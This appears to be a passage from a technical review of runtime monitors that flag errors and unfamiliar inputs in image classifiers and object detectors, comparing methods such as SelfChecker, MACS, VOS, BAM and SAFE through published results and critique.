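They monitored the last two hidden layers, a batch normalisation layer and the leaky ReLU layer after it, which applies the activation function described above. The test used 100 new images from Cityscapes, the same kind of images with added disturbances, and 100 images each from two other driving datasets, KITTI and A2D2. The table shows how many of each 100 the monitor flagged:

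| Test images | Leaky ReLU layer | Batch normalisation layer |
|---|---|---|
| Normal Cityscapes images | 3 | 6 |
| Gaussian noise, variance 0.02 | 7 | 9 |
| Gaussian noise, variance 0.04 | 91 | 92 |
| Gaussian noise, variance 0.06 | 100 | 100 |
| Black and white specks, strength 0.03 | 100 | 100 |
| Black and white specks, strength 0.06 | 100 | 100 |
| Adversarial noise, strength 0.02 | 65 | 61 |
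| Adversarial noise, strength 0.04 | 92 | 89 |
| Adversarial noise, strength 0.06 | 100 | 100 |
| KITTI | 100 | 100 |
| A2D2 | 100 | 100 |

Adversarial noise is a small change to the pixels that an attacker computes from the network to cause as much damage as possible. The false alarm rates on normal images, 3% and 6%, are close to the chosen rate of 5%. Strong disturbances trigger the alarm nearly every time.

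With weak Gaussian noise, the monitor flagged 7 of 100 noisy images against 3 of 100 clean ones, a difference that could easily be chance. Yet in the example that Hashemi and colleagues show, this noise already made PolyYolo miss many objects. They consider this less critical because the detector still found the large ones, but small objects in a street scene can include pedestrians further down the road. The monitor reacted only at the next noise level, where the detector found nothing correctly, so a driver would not have been warned before the detector failed completely.

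Hashemi and colleagues also chose the 5% threshold after looking at p-values for Cityscapes images with the same three levels of Gaussian noise, so the results for the other disturbances better indicate how well the monitor would work in unexpected conditions.

The perfect score on KITTI and A2D2 is hard to interpret. KITTI shows German streets, as Cityscapes largely does, and Hashemi and colleagues do not report how well PolyYolo detected objects in it. If the detector worked on some of these images, the alarms about them were false alarms. The monitor may have responded to a different camera. It keeps a separate range for every position in every feature map, so the ranges near the top reflect what sky and buildings look like in Cityscapes. A camera with a different height, angle or aspect ratio would put other things there.

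The monitor also produces one result per image rather than one per box. Suppose the detector mistakes a shadow covering 2% of the image for a pedestrian. If the shadow's influence stays local, it can push only about 2% of the units out of range, and the count may well vary more than that between ordinary street scenes. The experiment therefore shows that counts of unusual activations can reveal badly disturbed images, but it does not test whether they can reveal a false detection in a clear image.

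### Why the detector's monitor ignores classes

The earlier monitor for classifiers had separate ranges for each class, but Hashemi and colleagues dropped this separation for detectors. A classifier's image has one label, whereas a street scene with a car and a pedestrian would count towards the ranges of both classes, even though the pedestrian may fill only a tiny part of it. Pedestrians also appear in different places from one image to the next, so they affect different units. The ranges for both classes would therefore mostly reflect road, sky and buildings. Checking an image against each set of nearly identical ranges would take extra time and add little.

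The reasoning is sound for a monitor of whole images, but without classes such a monitor cannot detect that a truck has been reported as a car. This problem disappears if the monitor first cuts the patch for each bounding box out of the feature maps, as RoIAlign does, because each patch then has one reported class. Other researchers have since applied Henzinger-style boxes to the features of individual detections.

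### How class-specific is one filter?

Ranges for each class help only if filters respond differently to different classes. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding convolutional neural networks via discriminant feature analysis*, measured these differences in two versions of Fast R-CNN, the predecessor of Faster R-CNN. They recorded the maximum of each filter in the last convolutional layer for regions with known objects from 20 classes. For each filter and class, they set a threshold halfway between the average for objects of that class and the average for all other objects, and estimated how often it would misclassify an object.

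| Type of filter | Smaller network | Larger network |
|---|---|---|
| Responds to one class | 28 | 46 |
| Responds to several classes | 64 | 87 |
| Other, mostly general textures, shapes or colours | 164 | 379 |
| Total | 256 | 512 |

Only about one filter in ten was specific to a single class, and the share was slightly lower in the larger network than in the smaller one. Many of the other filters respond to a part that several classes share. One reacted to the wheels of both bicycles and motorbikes, so its value could not show that a motorbike had been wrongly detected as a bicycle.

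Groups of filters do better than single filters. Xu and colleagues took the 200 regions that came closest to the highest response on all filters in a group and counted how many belonged to the intended class. With one filter that responds to the tail of a car, 54% were cars. Adding a filter for car windows raised this to 86%, and adding one for the front of the car raised it to 90%. Results varied widely between classes. With the five best filters in the smaller network, the share was 92% for cars but only 21% for bottles. The larger network reached 95% for cars and 37% for bottles.

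Some filters separate classes well without responding to the object itself. In the smaller network, the filters that best identified dining tables responded to dishes and cups, and a group that helped to identify aeroplanes responded to the blue or grey around them. If the detector reports a bird in the sky as an aeroplane, the filters that respond to the sky will have values that are normal for an aeroplane, and using them in a monitor will make the error look more credible.

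Another way to measure how much a network depends on one filter is to switch that filter off. In *Neural Criticality*, Diviš and Hrúz (2021) tested whether a single failed filter, for instance after a hardware fault, could change a network's answer. They set the weights of one filter at a time to zero in four image classifiers and measured each filter's criticality. If the network still chose the right class, the criticality was the loss of confidence, so a fall from 0.9 to 0.6 gave 0.3. If the class became wrong, the criticality was between 1 and 2, depending on the network's confidence in the wrong class.

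In MobileNetV2 and EfficientNetB0, both designed to need little computing power, removing one filter could change the predicted class. Most of these filters were in early layers that compress many channels into a few. VGG16 and ResNet50V2, which are larger, stayed accurate even without their most critical filters. Removing a filter sometimes made the network more confident in the correct class. The test covered only two classes, street signs and mountain bikes, with 150 images each, all classified by the network with a confidence above 0.8. *Neural Criticality Metric for Object Detection Deep Neural Networks* (Diviš, Schuster and Hrúz, 2022) extended the measure to object detectors.

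A filter that can change the network's answer is an obvious one to monitor, and a compact network may have few enough of these filters to monitor each one individually. In VGG16, the decision is spread over many filters, so a monitor has to combine their values.

A simple count treats all filters alike, which wastes some of this information. *Discriminability-Driven Channel Selection for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) builds on the observation that some channels reveal unfamiliar input better than others. Engineers usually have no examples of that input in advance, so the method keeps only the channels that best separate the known classes. This is sensible for unknown objects, but the method could discard a general texture filter that might react to sensor noise even if it doesn't help distinguish cats from buses. *CORES* (2024) selects filters anew for each image. It finds the highest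 and lowest responses in a layer, measures how extreme and how frequent they are, and traces them back to the related filters in earlier layers. Both methods look for out-of-distribution input rather than errors.

### When wrong answers look normal

Ferreira, Guerin and colleagues (2023), in *SENA*, tested directly whether activation monitors find errors. They counted an alarm as right only if the classifier's answer was wrong, no matter how strange the image was. They compared the boxes of Henzinger and colleagues with three monitors that use only the final output, and with a new monitor of their own.

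Their monitor, SENA, stores activations from the second-to-last layer for a tenth of the training images, choosing the most typical of those the network classified correctly. It measures the distances between these stored activations, and the distances from them to the activations of training images the network got wrong. It takes its threshold from the range where the two sets of distances overlap. For a new image, SENA computes the average distance to the stored activations and raises an alarm if this exceeds the threshold.

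Ferreira and colleagues ranked the five monitors in each experiment by how well their alarms matched the errors. The table gives the average ranks, with 1 as the best:

| Monitor | New classes (16 experiments) | Altered images (16 experiments) |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes of intervals | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| SENA | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Energy (combines all raw class scores) | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| Largest raw class score | 3.7 | 2.6 |
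| Largest softmax probability | 4.0 | 3.8 |

Both activation monitors clearly beat the maximum-softmax baseline, but the size of their advantage is less certain. Ferreira and colleagues set the thresholds for the three output monitors on training images, which a network usually classifies correctly and with high confidence. Those thresholds may work poorly on new images, even if the scores separate errors from correct predictions well. Using AUROC would have removed this effect, but the researchers deliberately avoided measures that don't use a specific threshold.

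Both activation monitors raised many false alarms on blurred, rotated or otherwise altered images. Such images produce unusual activations, but the classifier often still gets them right. On ordinary images, the monitors missed errors, because some wrongly classified training images had activations closer to those of correct examples than some correct examples were to each other. No range or distance threshold can reject these errors without also rejecting correct classifications.

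The result is similar for lidar detectors. *FFAM* (2024) computes saliency maps, which mark the parts of the input that contributed most to a detection, and averages them separately for correct and false detections on KITTI. The two averages looked alike, so the detector apparently reports a false object because it has found much the same pattern as in a real one, though an average can hide differences between individual cases. In the input, however, false detections had more noise points around them and only about a third of the point density of correct detections.

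## Do the layers disagree when the answer is wrong?

Range checks compare a network's activations only with earlier examples of the class it predicted, so a truck reported as a car can pass if its activations lie within the normal range for cars. A stricter monitor compares each layer's activations with examples of every class and takes the best match as that layer's inferred class. If the network predicts "car" but most layers match "truck" better, the prediction is suspect.

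This can only work if the right answer is present somewhere inside the network when the output is wrong. *Self-Checking Deep Neural Networks in Deployment* cites a finding by Kaya and colleagues that some earlier layers sometimes match the right class, and the final layer then changes the answer to a wrong one. In one example, a small network classified a handwritten 6 as a 1. The first of its three convolutional layers also matched 1, but the second and third matched 6. A single mismatch is weak evidence of an error, though. When the same network correctly classified a 3, its third layer matched 2.

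### Nearest neighbours and a second network

Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, proposed looking up similar training images at every layer. They run the training images through a finished network and store each layer's activations. For a new image, they find the 75 training images with the most similar activations at each layer and note their labels. A candidate class $j$ gets a score, which is the number of these neighbours with a different label, added up over all layers $\lambda$:

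$$\alpha(x,j)=\sum_{\lambda}\left(\text{neighbours at layer } \lambda \text{ with a label other than } j\right)$$

Three layers give 225 neighbours. If 55 of them have a label other than "6", the score of "6" is 55. Comparing this score with the scores of held-out images gives a p-value, as in the monitor of Hashemi and colleagues. If 300 of 750 held-out images score at least 55 for their own true class, the p-value is 0.4. The class with the highest p-value becomes the answer, and this p-value is the answer's credibility. A low credibility means that even the best-supported class has unusually few matching neighbours.

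Taking the answer from the neighbours instead of the network hardly changed the accuracy, which rose from 90.6% to 90.9% on photographs of house numbers. For images of unfamiliar classes and geometrically distorted images, the credibility was below 10%, while the network's softmax score was between 20% and 50%. However, credibility and softmax scores are not on the same scale. A 10% credibility cut-off would also reject up to about a tenth of ordinary images.

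Papernot and McDaniel argue that whenever a network misclassifies an image, some of its layers must disagree. They reason that a picture of a truck starts out as a truck, so if the output is "car", some layer must have moved it from one class to the other. But the pixels of a white truck may already resemble those of white cars more than those of other trucks. In that case, it may be that no layer matches the picture to "truck", so there is no disagreement to detect. The method also takes a lot of memory and computation, since it has to store and search the activations of every training image.

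DeChant, Han and Lipson (2019), in *Predicting the Accuracy of Neural Networks from Final and Intermediate Layer Outputs*, replaced the search with a second network. They trained it to predict whether the first network's answer was correct, using either the first network's final output or the output of one intermediate layer. Its predictions were 65% to 85% accurate over a wide range of tasks. How good this is depends on how often the first network is right, because if it is right 80% of the time, a monitor that never raises an alarm is also 80% accurate.

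### How SelfChecker counts agreement

SelfChecker, the monitor from *Self-Checking Deep Neural Networks in Deployment*, estimates a density for every combination of layer and class. The density is high where that class's training examples are common. SelfChecker first reduces each feature map to its mean and drops values that hardly vary. It then places a small bell curve $K$ on each of the $m$ training examples $x_i$ and averages the curves. For a single value, the formula is:

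$$\hat f(x)=\frac{1}{mh}\sum_{i=1}^{m}K\!\left(\frac{x-x_i}{h}\right)$$

The width $h$ sets how far each example's influence reaches. Suppose a filter's mean was 2, 3 and 4 for three cars and 6, 7 and 8 for three trucks, and the width is 1. If a new image gives 4.5, the density is 0.17 for cars and 0.05 for trucks, so the inferred class is "car". In a real layer, the density covers all the remaining filters together, so it can also reflect unusual combinations of ordinary values.

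SelfChecker then measures how many of the layers it uses match the network's answer:

$$\delta=\frac{\text{chosen layers whose inferred class is the network's answer}}{\text{all chosen layers}}$$

Suppose the network's answer is "car" and SelfChecker uses eight layers to check that class. Three layers match "car", four match "truck" and one matches "bus". The agreement is 3/8 = 0.375, which is below the cut-off of 0.5, so SelfChecker flags a possible error. If four layers matched "car", the agreement would be exactly 0.5, which is not low under SelfChecker's definition, but the published algorithm would still flag a possible error.

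Before raising an alarm about a suspected error, SelfChecker works out an alternative answer from layers it has chosen for this purpose. It raises the alarm only if the alternative differs from the network's answer. A similar check can add an alarm where the first count found no problem. For a 20-layer network that classifies pictures of clothes, this step cut false alarms from 323 to 91, while detected errors fell only from 402 to 376.

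SelfChecker chooses layers separately for each predicted class. It tries every combination of layers on labelled validation images and keeps the one with the best F1 score, which rises with errors found and falls with false alarms and missed errors. A network with 8 layers has 255 combinations and one with 20 layers has more than a million, but there are far fewer errors to test them on. A 16-layer network that misclassifies about 1.1% of handwritten digits would make only about 11 errors per class on 10,000 validation images, so some of its 65,535 combinations will fit those errors by chance.

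### Test results

The first tests covered ten combinations of network and image collection. On average, SelfChecker flagged 60.56% of wrong predictions and 2.04% of correct ones. Xiao, Beschastnikh and colleagues, in *Self-Checking Deep Neural Networks for Anomalies and Adversaries in Deployment*, later presented an extended version, SelfChecker++. It flagged 63.10% of wrong predictions and 5.77% of correct ones, averaged over twelve combinations. Five of the twelve show how much the results vary:

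| Images | Layers | Network's accuracy | Wrong predictions flagged | Correct predictions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 16 | 98.9% | 74.3% | 0.3% |
| Clothes | 16 | 93.8% | 46.9% | 0.9% |
| Photographs, 10 classes | 16 | 92.2% | 49.3% | 1.2% |
| Photographs, 100 classes | 16 | 66.8% | 84.2% | 6.6% |
| Photographs, 100 classes | 8 | 44.0% | 92.3% | 48.5% |

Both versions raise alarms in the same way, and their results for the original ten combinations are identical. The averages differ only because Xiao and colleagues added two combinations, one of which is the last row of the table. The network in that row gets more than half of its images wrong. Its intermediate layers probably don't separate 100 classes well either, so they often fail to match a correct answer.

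SelfChecker++ adds a step after an alarm, in which an image generator produces a similar picture that fits the training data better and the network classifies that picture instead. Xiao and colleagues also tested the alarms on deliberately altered images, where SelfChecker++ flagged on average 70.09% of wrong predictions and 4.05% of correct ones.

SelfChecker did better than three other monitors in the first tests. Dissector, which retrains small classifiers on top of several layers, came closest in errors found, with 60.13%, but it flagged nearly 8% of correct predictions. ConfidNet, a second network that learns to estimate confidence, found 54.30% of the errors and flagged about 4% of correct predictions. SelfOracle found only 10.65% of the errors, but it was designed for video from a moving car.

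On two networks that steer a simulated car, SelfChecker found 99% and 93% of the anomalies, compared with 77% and 81% for SelfOracle. SelfChecker's false alarm rates were 9.4% and 4.6%. But a steering angle has no class, so here SelfChecker looked for unusually low densities instead of layers that match a different class.

The comparison omits the simplest baseline, a threshold on the softmax score. *Self-Checking Deep Neural Networks in Deployment* rejects this score as unreliable because, for one network, 63% of wrong predictions had a softmax score above 0.8. But a score can be high on errors and still generally rank them below correct predictions, as with the digit classifier of Hendrycks and Gimpel, so it is unclear whether SelfChecker finds errors that the softmax score would miss.

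### MACS compares the whole pattern

*Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples* (Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues, 2025) did include the softmax score in its tests. Its method, MACS (Multi-layer Analysis for Confidence Scoring), also uses a share for each class at each layer, so it keeps the strength of each layer's preference, which SelfChecker discards. SelfChecker counts a layer that barely favours "truck" the same as one that clearly favours it.

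Its first step shrinks the data. A layer multiplies its input $x$ by a grid of weights, which together with the layer's constant terms form a matrix $A$. A standard decomposition of this matrix finds the input directions that the layer amplifies most:

$$A=P\Sigma Q^{\top},\qquad v=Q'^{\top}\begin{bmatrix}x\\1\end{bmatrix}$$

$Q'$ contains only the strongest few directions, and $v$ is the input's position along them. This drops input patterns that the weights almost cancel out, since they would hardly affect later layers.

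Next, MACS clusters the training images by their positions $v$, without using the labels, and then counts how often each label occurs in each cluster. Suppose cluster A holds 90% cars and 10% trucks, and cluster B holds 20% cars and 80% trucks. If a new image belongs 70% to A and 30% to B, its share for "car" at this layer is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69, and its share for "truck" is 0.31.

The shares from all layers, side by side, form a map of the image. MACS builds a typical map for each class from training images that the network classified correctly and with high confidence. The score of a new image is the cosine similarity between its map and the typical map of the predicted class, which is 1 if the two have the same proportions throughout. Here is an invented example for images that the network classified as cars:

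| Map | Early layer: car, truck | Late layer: car, truck | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical car | 0.60, 0.40 | 0.95, 0.05 | |
| First image | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.69, 0.31 | 0.95 |
| Second image | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.20, 0.80 | 0.56 |

The early layer hardly separates cars from trucks even in typical cases, so an even split there lowers the first image's score only slightly. The late layer normally favours cars strongly. The second image breaks this pattern, so it gets a low score.

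Capelli and colleagues tested MACS on two networks trained on photographs of 100 classes. VGG16 is a convolutional network, and ViT-B16 is a transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches that can all influence each other. The unfamiliar images showed scenes and house numbers. The adversarial noise came from four attacks: BIM and PGD produce wrong answers with high confidence, and the other two produce wrong answers with low confidence. The table gives the AUROC:

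| Task | VGG16: MACS | VGG16: softmax | ViT-B16: MACS | ViT-B16: softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misclassified images | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Unfamiliar scenes | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| House numbers | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| BIM attack | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.85 | 0.56 |
| PGD attack | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.55 |
| Carlini–Wagner attack | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| DeepFool attack | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.93 |

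For ordinary errors, the plain softmax score ranks predictions better than MACS does. MACS has a slight lead at the threshold where each monitor accepts 95% of correct predictions. There it catches 37% of VGG16's errors and 45% of ViT-B16's, compared with 35% and 43% for the softmax score. MACS is clearly better only on attacks that cause confident errors, where the softmax score is close to chance. It also adds about 2.8 times VGG16's own computing time and 0.95 times ViT-B16's.

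The likely reason is that an ambiguous image affects both signals. If an animal looks half like a cat and half like a dog, the layers give mixed results, but the softmax score is also low. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) reports something similar for agreement between slightly altered copies of an image. Averaging the softmax scores of the copies gave an AUROC of 0.865, the same as using the score of a single image. Counting how many copies received the same label gave only 0.742. That study compared copies rather than layers, but in both cases counting labels discards how close each decision was.

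### Later work from the same group

*Theory and Applications of Pervasive Signal Processing* (Manovi, 2026), a doctoral thesis from the University of Bologna, continues this line of work with an experiment on the second-to-last layer of a small network. Nine of the layer's 1,024 directions were enough to keep the network's accuracy within 0.1%, so the information that separates ten classes takes up very little of the layer. Manovi then checked whether the clusters in this layer led to the same class as the network's output. For most images they did, and the answer was correct. But the clusters also fully matched some wrong outputs, and a monitor that checks for disagreement cannot detect these errors.

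In a second experiment, Manovi gradually blended a picture of one class into a picture of another. The network's softmax score switched almost abruptly from the first class to the second, while a score computed from the clusters began to fall earlier and changed smoothly. Smoothness is partly a matter of scale, so this is not clear evidence of an early warning. Dividing the raw class scores by a constant before applying softmax would also make the switch more gradual, without adding any information.

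The thesis also shows layer maps for individual predictions with softmax scores above 0.99. In a correct example, the support for competing classes faded steadily from layer to layer. In a wrong one, it persisted or fluctuated in the middle layers, although the deepest layers clearly favoured one class. Because these maps only illustrate individual predictions, they cannot show how often this difference appears. *Listen to the Layers* (2026) similarly uses the differences between successive middle layers in language models as a sign of invented content.

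### Which depth is informative?

Early layers respond to edges, colours and simple textures, which many classes share. The closest match for a red car may be a red fire engine, and this says little about whether the network will get the car right. Take a network that classifies 900 of 1,000 images correctly. Suppose that the inferred class of an early layer differs from the answer for 80% of the correct predictions and 85% of the wrong ones, and that a late layer's differs for 3% and 40%:

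| Layer | Mismatches on correct predictions | Mismatches on wrong predictions | Share of mismatches that reveal an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 720 | 85 | 11% |
| Late | 27 | 40 | 60% |

A mismatch in the early layer is almost useless for detecting errors, since 10% of all predictions are wrong anyway. The very last layers can also be uninformative, because the output depends directly on them and they tend to match it whether it is right or wrong. The most useful layers are probably in between, and their position can vary with the network and the class.

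Capelli and colleagues leave out the first three convolutional layers of VGG16. When tuning the method, Manovi requires only that the true class be among the several best matches in early layers, and allows fewer matches towards the output. Some mismatches are harmless even in later layers. In the map of a correctly classified sunflower, Manovi found a weaker trail of support for "bee" across the layers. The typical map for sunflowers has the same trail, so the sunflower still scored 0.9. The trail is probably there because photographs of flowers often include insects.

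*Self-Checking Deep Neural Networks in Deployment* measured how much the choice of layers matters. The test used a 16-layer network on pictures of clothes, without the second check that cancels alarms:

| Layers used | Errors flagged, of 625 | False alarms, of 9,375 |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 280 | 482 |
| All layers | 209 | 230 |
| Best combination for each class | 317 | 329 |

Choosing layers by search beats choosing them at random in both columns. Compared with using all layers, it finds 108 more errors but raises 99 more false alarms, so whether it is better depends on how harmful a false alarm is.

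More layers don't automatically help because their values are not independent. Suppose each of $m$ layers gives a score with variance $\sigma^2$, and any two scores have correlation $\rho$. The variance of their average is then:

$$\sigma^2\,\frac{1+(m-1)\rho}{m}$$

Averaging eight independent layers would reduce the variance to an eighth of its original value. If the correlation between layers is 0.8, the variance falls only to 83%. High correlations are likely because every layer computes its values from earlier ones. *Hyper-FSAD* (2026), a study of anomaly detection, proves that the gain from combining layers comes from complementary evidence, not the number of layers, and that a layer whose evidence often favors the wrong answer can make the result worse.

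### From one image to one box

Deep k-Nearest Neighbors, SelfChecker and MACS were all tested on networks that assign one class to a whole image. A street scene has no single class, so a monitor for object detectors has to infer a class from the patch for each box and build its densities or clusters from patches around labelled objects.

SelfChecker's search for the best layers would not scale to a typical detector. The backbone of YOLOv3 has 52 convolutional layers, which allow about 4.5 quadrillion combinations for each class. Engineers would have to choose a few layers in advance, as SAFE does.

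Speed is another obstacle. SelfChecker takes about 35 milliseconds per image on average. The networks themselves run in about a millisecond, so nearly all of that time goes into the density estimates. Repeating the estimates for 20 boxes would take 0.7 seconds, far too long for video. The clusters in MACS take less computation to evaluate, but that computation would also grow with the number of boxes.

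The box-level estimators of Nakaya and colleagues resemble the second network of DeChant and colleagues more than they resemble SelfChecker, because they learn directly from labelled errors. Internal features rarely improved their detection of class confusion, the error that disagreement between layers should reveal best, which is a reason for caution about layer agreement. Agreement also doesn't help detect duplicates or badly placed boxes, since every layer can match "car" in a second box around the same car.

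SelfChecker can miss background errors because it always infers the class with the highest density, even if all the densities are tiny. For a patch of wet road, the density at one layer might be one billionth for "car" and one trillionth for "truck". SelfChecker would then infer "car" from that layer, and if it did the same for enough layers, it would accept a false "car" detection. To catch these errors, a detector's monitor also needs either a minimum density, below which a patch matches no class, or a separate background class with its own examples.

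## Can internal values separate real objects from noise, background and unknown things?

A detector for road users may report a pedestrian where the image contains only sensor noise, a patch of wet road, or a horse. These are all background errors, and a monitor can miss them if it only checks which known class fits best. Researchers have tried rejecting boxes whose internal values lie too far from those of known objects, and training the detector on unfamiliar things so that it treats them as background. Nearly all the experiments concern unknown objects such as the horse, and there is much less evidence on noise and ordinary background.

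### Measuring the distance to known objects

The second stage of a Faster R-CNN detector turns each region into a list of numbers, often 1,024 of them, from which the last layer computes the class scores. This list is the box's feature vector $h$. For each class $k$, the natural reference point is the average vector $\mu_k$ of that class's training objects. A plain distance to this average treats all directions alike, although some values vary far more than others and many rise and fall together. The Mahalanobis distance allows for this:

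$$d_k(h)=\sqrt{(h-\mu_k)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(h-\mu_k)}$$

The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ records how much each value varies and how strongly each pair varies together. Suppose two values each have a variance of 1, and the correlation between them is 0.9. A box that is one unit above the car average on both values has a Mahalanobis distance of 1.03. A box that is one unit above on one value and one unit below on the other has a distance of 4.47, because cars rarely show that combination. The plain distance is 1.41 in both cases, and a monitor with a separate interval for each value would accept both boxes.

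This works well only if a class forms one compact cloud around its average. The nearest-neighbour distance doesn't require this. The monitor stores the feature vectors of many training objects and measures the distance from the new box's vector to the $k$-th closest one. Wilson and colleagues got the best results with the 100th. Using a neighbour further down the list prevents one odd training example from making a strange box look normal.

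Du, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *VOS*, used the class averages and the covariance matrix to create artificial unknown objects. VOS (virtual outlier synthesis) fits a bell-shaped cloud to each class in the second-to-last layer, draws random points from it, and keeps only very unlikely ones near its edge. These points are feature vectors rather than pictures, so VOS needs no image generator. The detector then trains on real objects and artificial points together, and learns to give real objects low energy and artificial points high energy:

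$$E=-\log\sum_{k} w_k\,e^{z_k}$$

Here $z_k$ are the raw class scores and $w_k$ are learned weights. The raw scores 5, 2, 2 and −2, −5, −5 give the same softmax probabilities, but with all weights set to 1, their energies are −5.1 and 1.9.

To test VOS, Du and colleagues trained detectors on PASCAL VOC, a set of everyday photographs with 20 classes, and on the driving dataset BDD-100K. They then ran the detectors on photographs from COCO and OpenImages that were supposed to contain no object of a known class, so that every reported box would be a false detection. Wilson and colleagues later added the nearest-neighbour distance. Each cell gives the AUROC and the FPR95:

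| Monitor | VOC detector, COCO | VOC detector, OpenImages | BDD detector, COCO | BDD detector, OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax probability | 0.83, 71.0% | 0.82, 73.1% | 0.76, 80.9% | 0.77, 79.0% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.59, 96.5% | 0.57, 96.3% | 0.85, 57.7% | 0.87, 60.2% |
| 100th nearest neighbour | 0.86, 54.5% | 0.85, 55.7% | 0.87, 47.3% | 0.88, 44.5% |
| VOS | 0.89, 47.5% | 0.85, 51.3% | 0.87, 44.3% | 0.89, 35.5% |

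The Mahalanobis distance clearly beat the softmax score for the driving detector but was little better than chance for the VOC detector, perhaps because classes such as "bird" and "chair" vary too much in shape to form a single cluster. The nearest-neighbour distance beat the softmax score in all four tests. VOS had the lowest FPR95 in every test, but its AUROC was barely higher than that of the nearest-neighbour distance, and it requires retraining the detector.

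### Boxes around known features

*BAM* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2024) handles irregular classes by covering each one with many small regions. It takes the boxes of intervals used in classifier monitors and adapts them to Faster R-CNN. These boxes lie in the space of feature vectors, not in the image, so "feature box" is a clearer name for them.

BAM collects the 1,024 values behind each training detection, splits each class into clusters and draws a feature box around every cluster, with one interval per value. It enlarges the feature boxes until they contain 95% of the known detections. The distance to a feature box is the total amount by which the values fall outside their intervals. With intervals of 0 to 2 and 1 to 4, the point (3, 0.5) has a distance of 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. During use, BAM rejects a "car" if its vector lies outside every feature box for cars.

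BAM had a lower FPR95 than VOS in 16 of 18 tests. With a ResNet-50 backbone and BDD-100K as the known data, BAM accepted 37.8% of the false detections on COCO photographs, while VOS accepted 48.9%. With KITTI as the known data, BAM accepted 3.7% and VOS accepted 16.0%.

In the KITTI test, which gave an almost perfect result, all the known objects come from a camera on a car and all the unknown ones from ordinary photographs. A monitor could therefore separate the two partly by image style, much as the PolyYolo monitor may have reacted to a different camera. A better test for a car would use unknown objects filmed by the same camera on the same roads.

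The method is fast enough for many uses. With 7,000 feature boxes for cars, it raised the processing time for an image with 1,000 candidate regions from 85.4 to 94.4 milliseconds. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) extends such monitors from the final fully connected layer to convolutional layers and reports strong results on several benchmarks.

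### SAFE reads the backbone

VOS and BAM use layers near the output. Those layers have to separate the known classes, so they may discard whatever distinguishes a moth from an umbrella if no known class depends on it. Wilson and colleagues therefore looked for layers further back that preserve such differences. They describe what a good layer $f$ should do with an inequality:

$$L_1\,\lVert x-x^*\rVert \;\le\; \lVert f(x)-f(x^*)\rVert \;\le\; L_2\,\lVert x-x^*\rVert$$

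The lower limit means that two different inputs $x$ and $x^*$ must have different features, a property called sensitivity. The upper limit prevents a tiny change in the input from causing a huge change in the features. Ordinary training guarantees neither, but earlier work on classifiers found that residual connections favour sensitivity. A residual block adds its input $x$ to the result of a calculation $g(x)$, giving $y = x + g(x)$. Even if $g$ gives the moth and the umbrella the same values, the added input can keep their features different.

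Batch normalisation then makes unfamiliar values stand out. It subtracts each channel's training-data mean and divides by the training-data standard deviation. Suppose the mean was 2 and the standard deviation 0.5. Values between 1 and 3 from familiar objects become values between −2 and 2, while a 5 from an unfamiliar object becomes a 6. Because the stored mean and standard deviation don't fit unfamiliar data, they produce extreme values that can pass through later layers and cause a confident wrong answer.

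Wilson and colleagues expected the clearest signal where a convolution on a residual connection is followed directly by batch normalisation. The connection copies the input in most of the ResNet-50 backbone's 16 residual blocks, but four have this arrangement because the number of channels changes there. SAFE takes one value per channel from these four layers, which have 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 channels, so each reported box gets a vector of 3,840 numbers.

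A small network with three fully connected layers turns this vector into a score between 0 and 1. It needs examples of abnormal vectors, but engineers don't know in advance which unknown objects a car will meet. SAFE makes substitutes by disturbing the training images:

$$x^{o}=x+\varepsilon\cdot\text{sign}\left(\nabla_x J\right)$$

$J$ is the detector's training error, and its gradient $\nabla_x J$ indicates whether raising or lowering a pixel value would increase the error. SAFE moves every pixel value by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that increases the error. It finds the boxes on the clean image and takes vectors from the same places in both the clean and disturbed images. The small network then learns to tell the clean vectors from the disturbed ones, without training on unknown objects or changing the detector.

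These are the results on the same four tests, again as AUROC and FPR95:

| Backbone | VOC detector, COCO | VOC detector, OpenImages | BDD detector, COCO | BDD detector, OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.80, 47.4% | 0.92, 20.1% | 0.89, 32.6% | 0.95, 16.0% |
| RegNetX-4.0GF | 0.87, 36.3% | 0.94, 17.7% | 0.94, 21.7% | 0.96, 14.0% |

On OpenImages, SAFE with ResNet-50 accepted fewer than half as many false detections as VOS did with the same backbone. SAFE's result with the VOC detector on COCO was much weaker, with an AUROC below even the softmax score's 0.83. It still had a lower FPR95 than softmax there, so it was better at one strict threshold but worse at ranking overall. Its AUROC differed by 0.12 between the two collections of unknown objects, so a good result on one benchmark does not reliably predict the result on another.

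To check the choice of layers, Wilson and colleagues trained the small network on other sets of layers from the VOC detector:

| Layers | OpenImages | COCO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 random layer | 0.75, 69.2% | 0.68, 82.6% |
| 4 random layers | 0.69, 77.9% | 0.65, 83.9% |
| 16 random layers | 0.73, 66.1% | 0.67, 75.8% |
| 12 other residual connections | 0.91, 24.8% | 0.82, 48.5% |
| All 60 layers | 0.90, 26.7% | 0.81, 48.6% |
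| The 4 layers in SAFE | 0.92, 20.1% | 0.80, 47.4% |

The four chosen layers did far better than random ones. On COCO they roughly tied with all 60 layers, so their main advantage there is that they allow the small network to be much smaller. Batch normalisation can't fully explain their success, since it follows almost every layer in the backbone and most of those layers did badly. Some layers in the middle of the backbone also worked well, although the theory did not single them out.

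The strength of the disturbance, $\varepsilon$, also matters. With ResNet-50, values between 4 and 8 worked well in every test, while very large values destroyed too much of the image. Wilson and colleagues used 1 for the RegNetX backbone. A new detector may therefore need its own setting, which engineers can check only if they have unknown objects to test it on.

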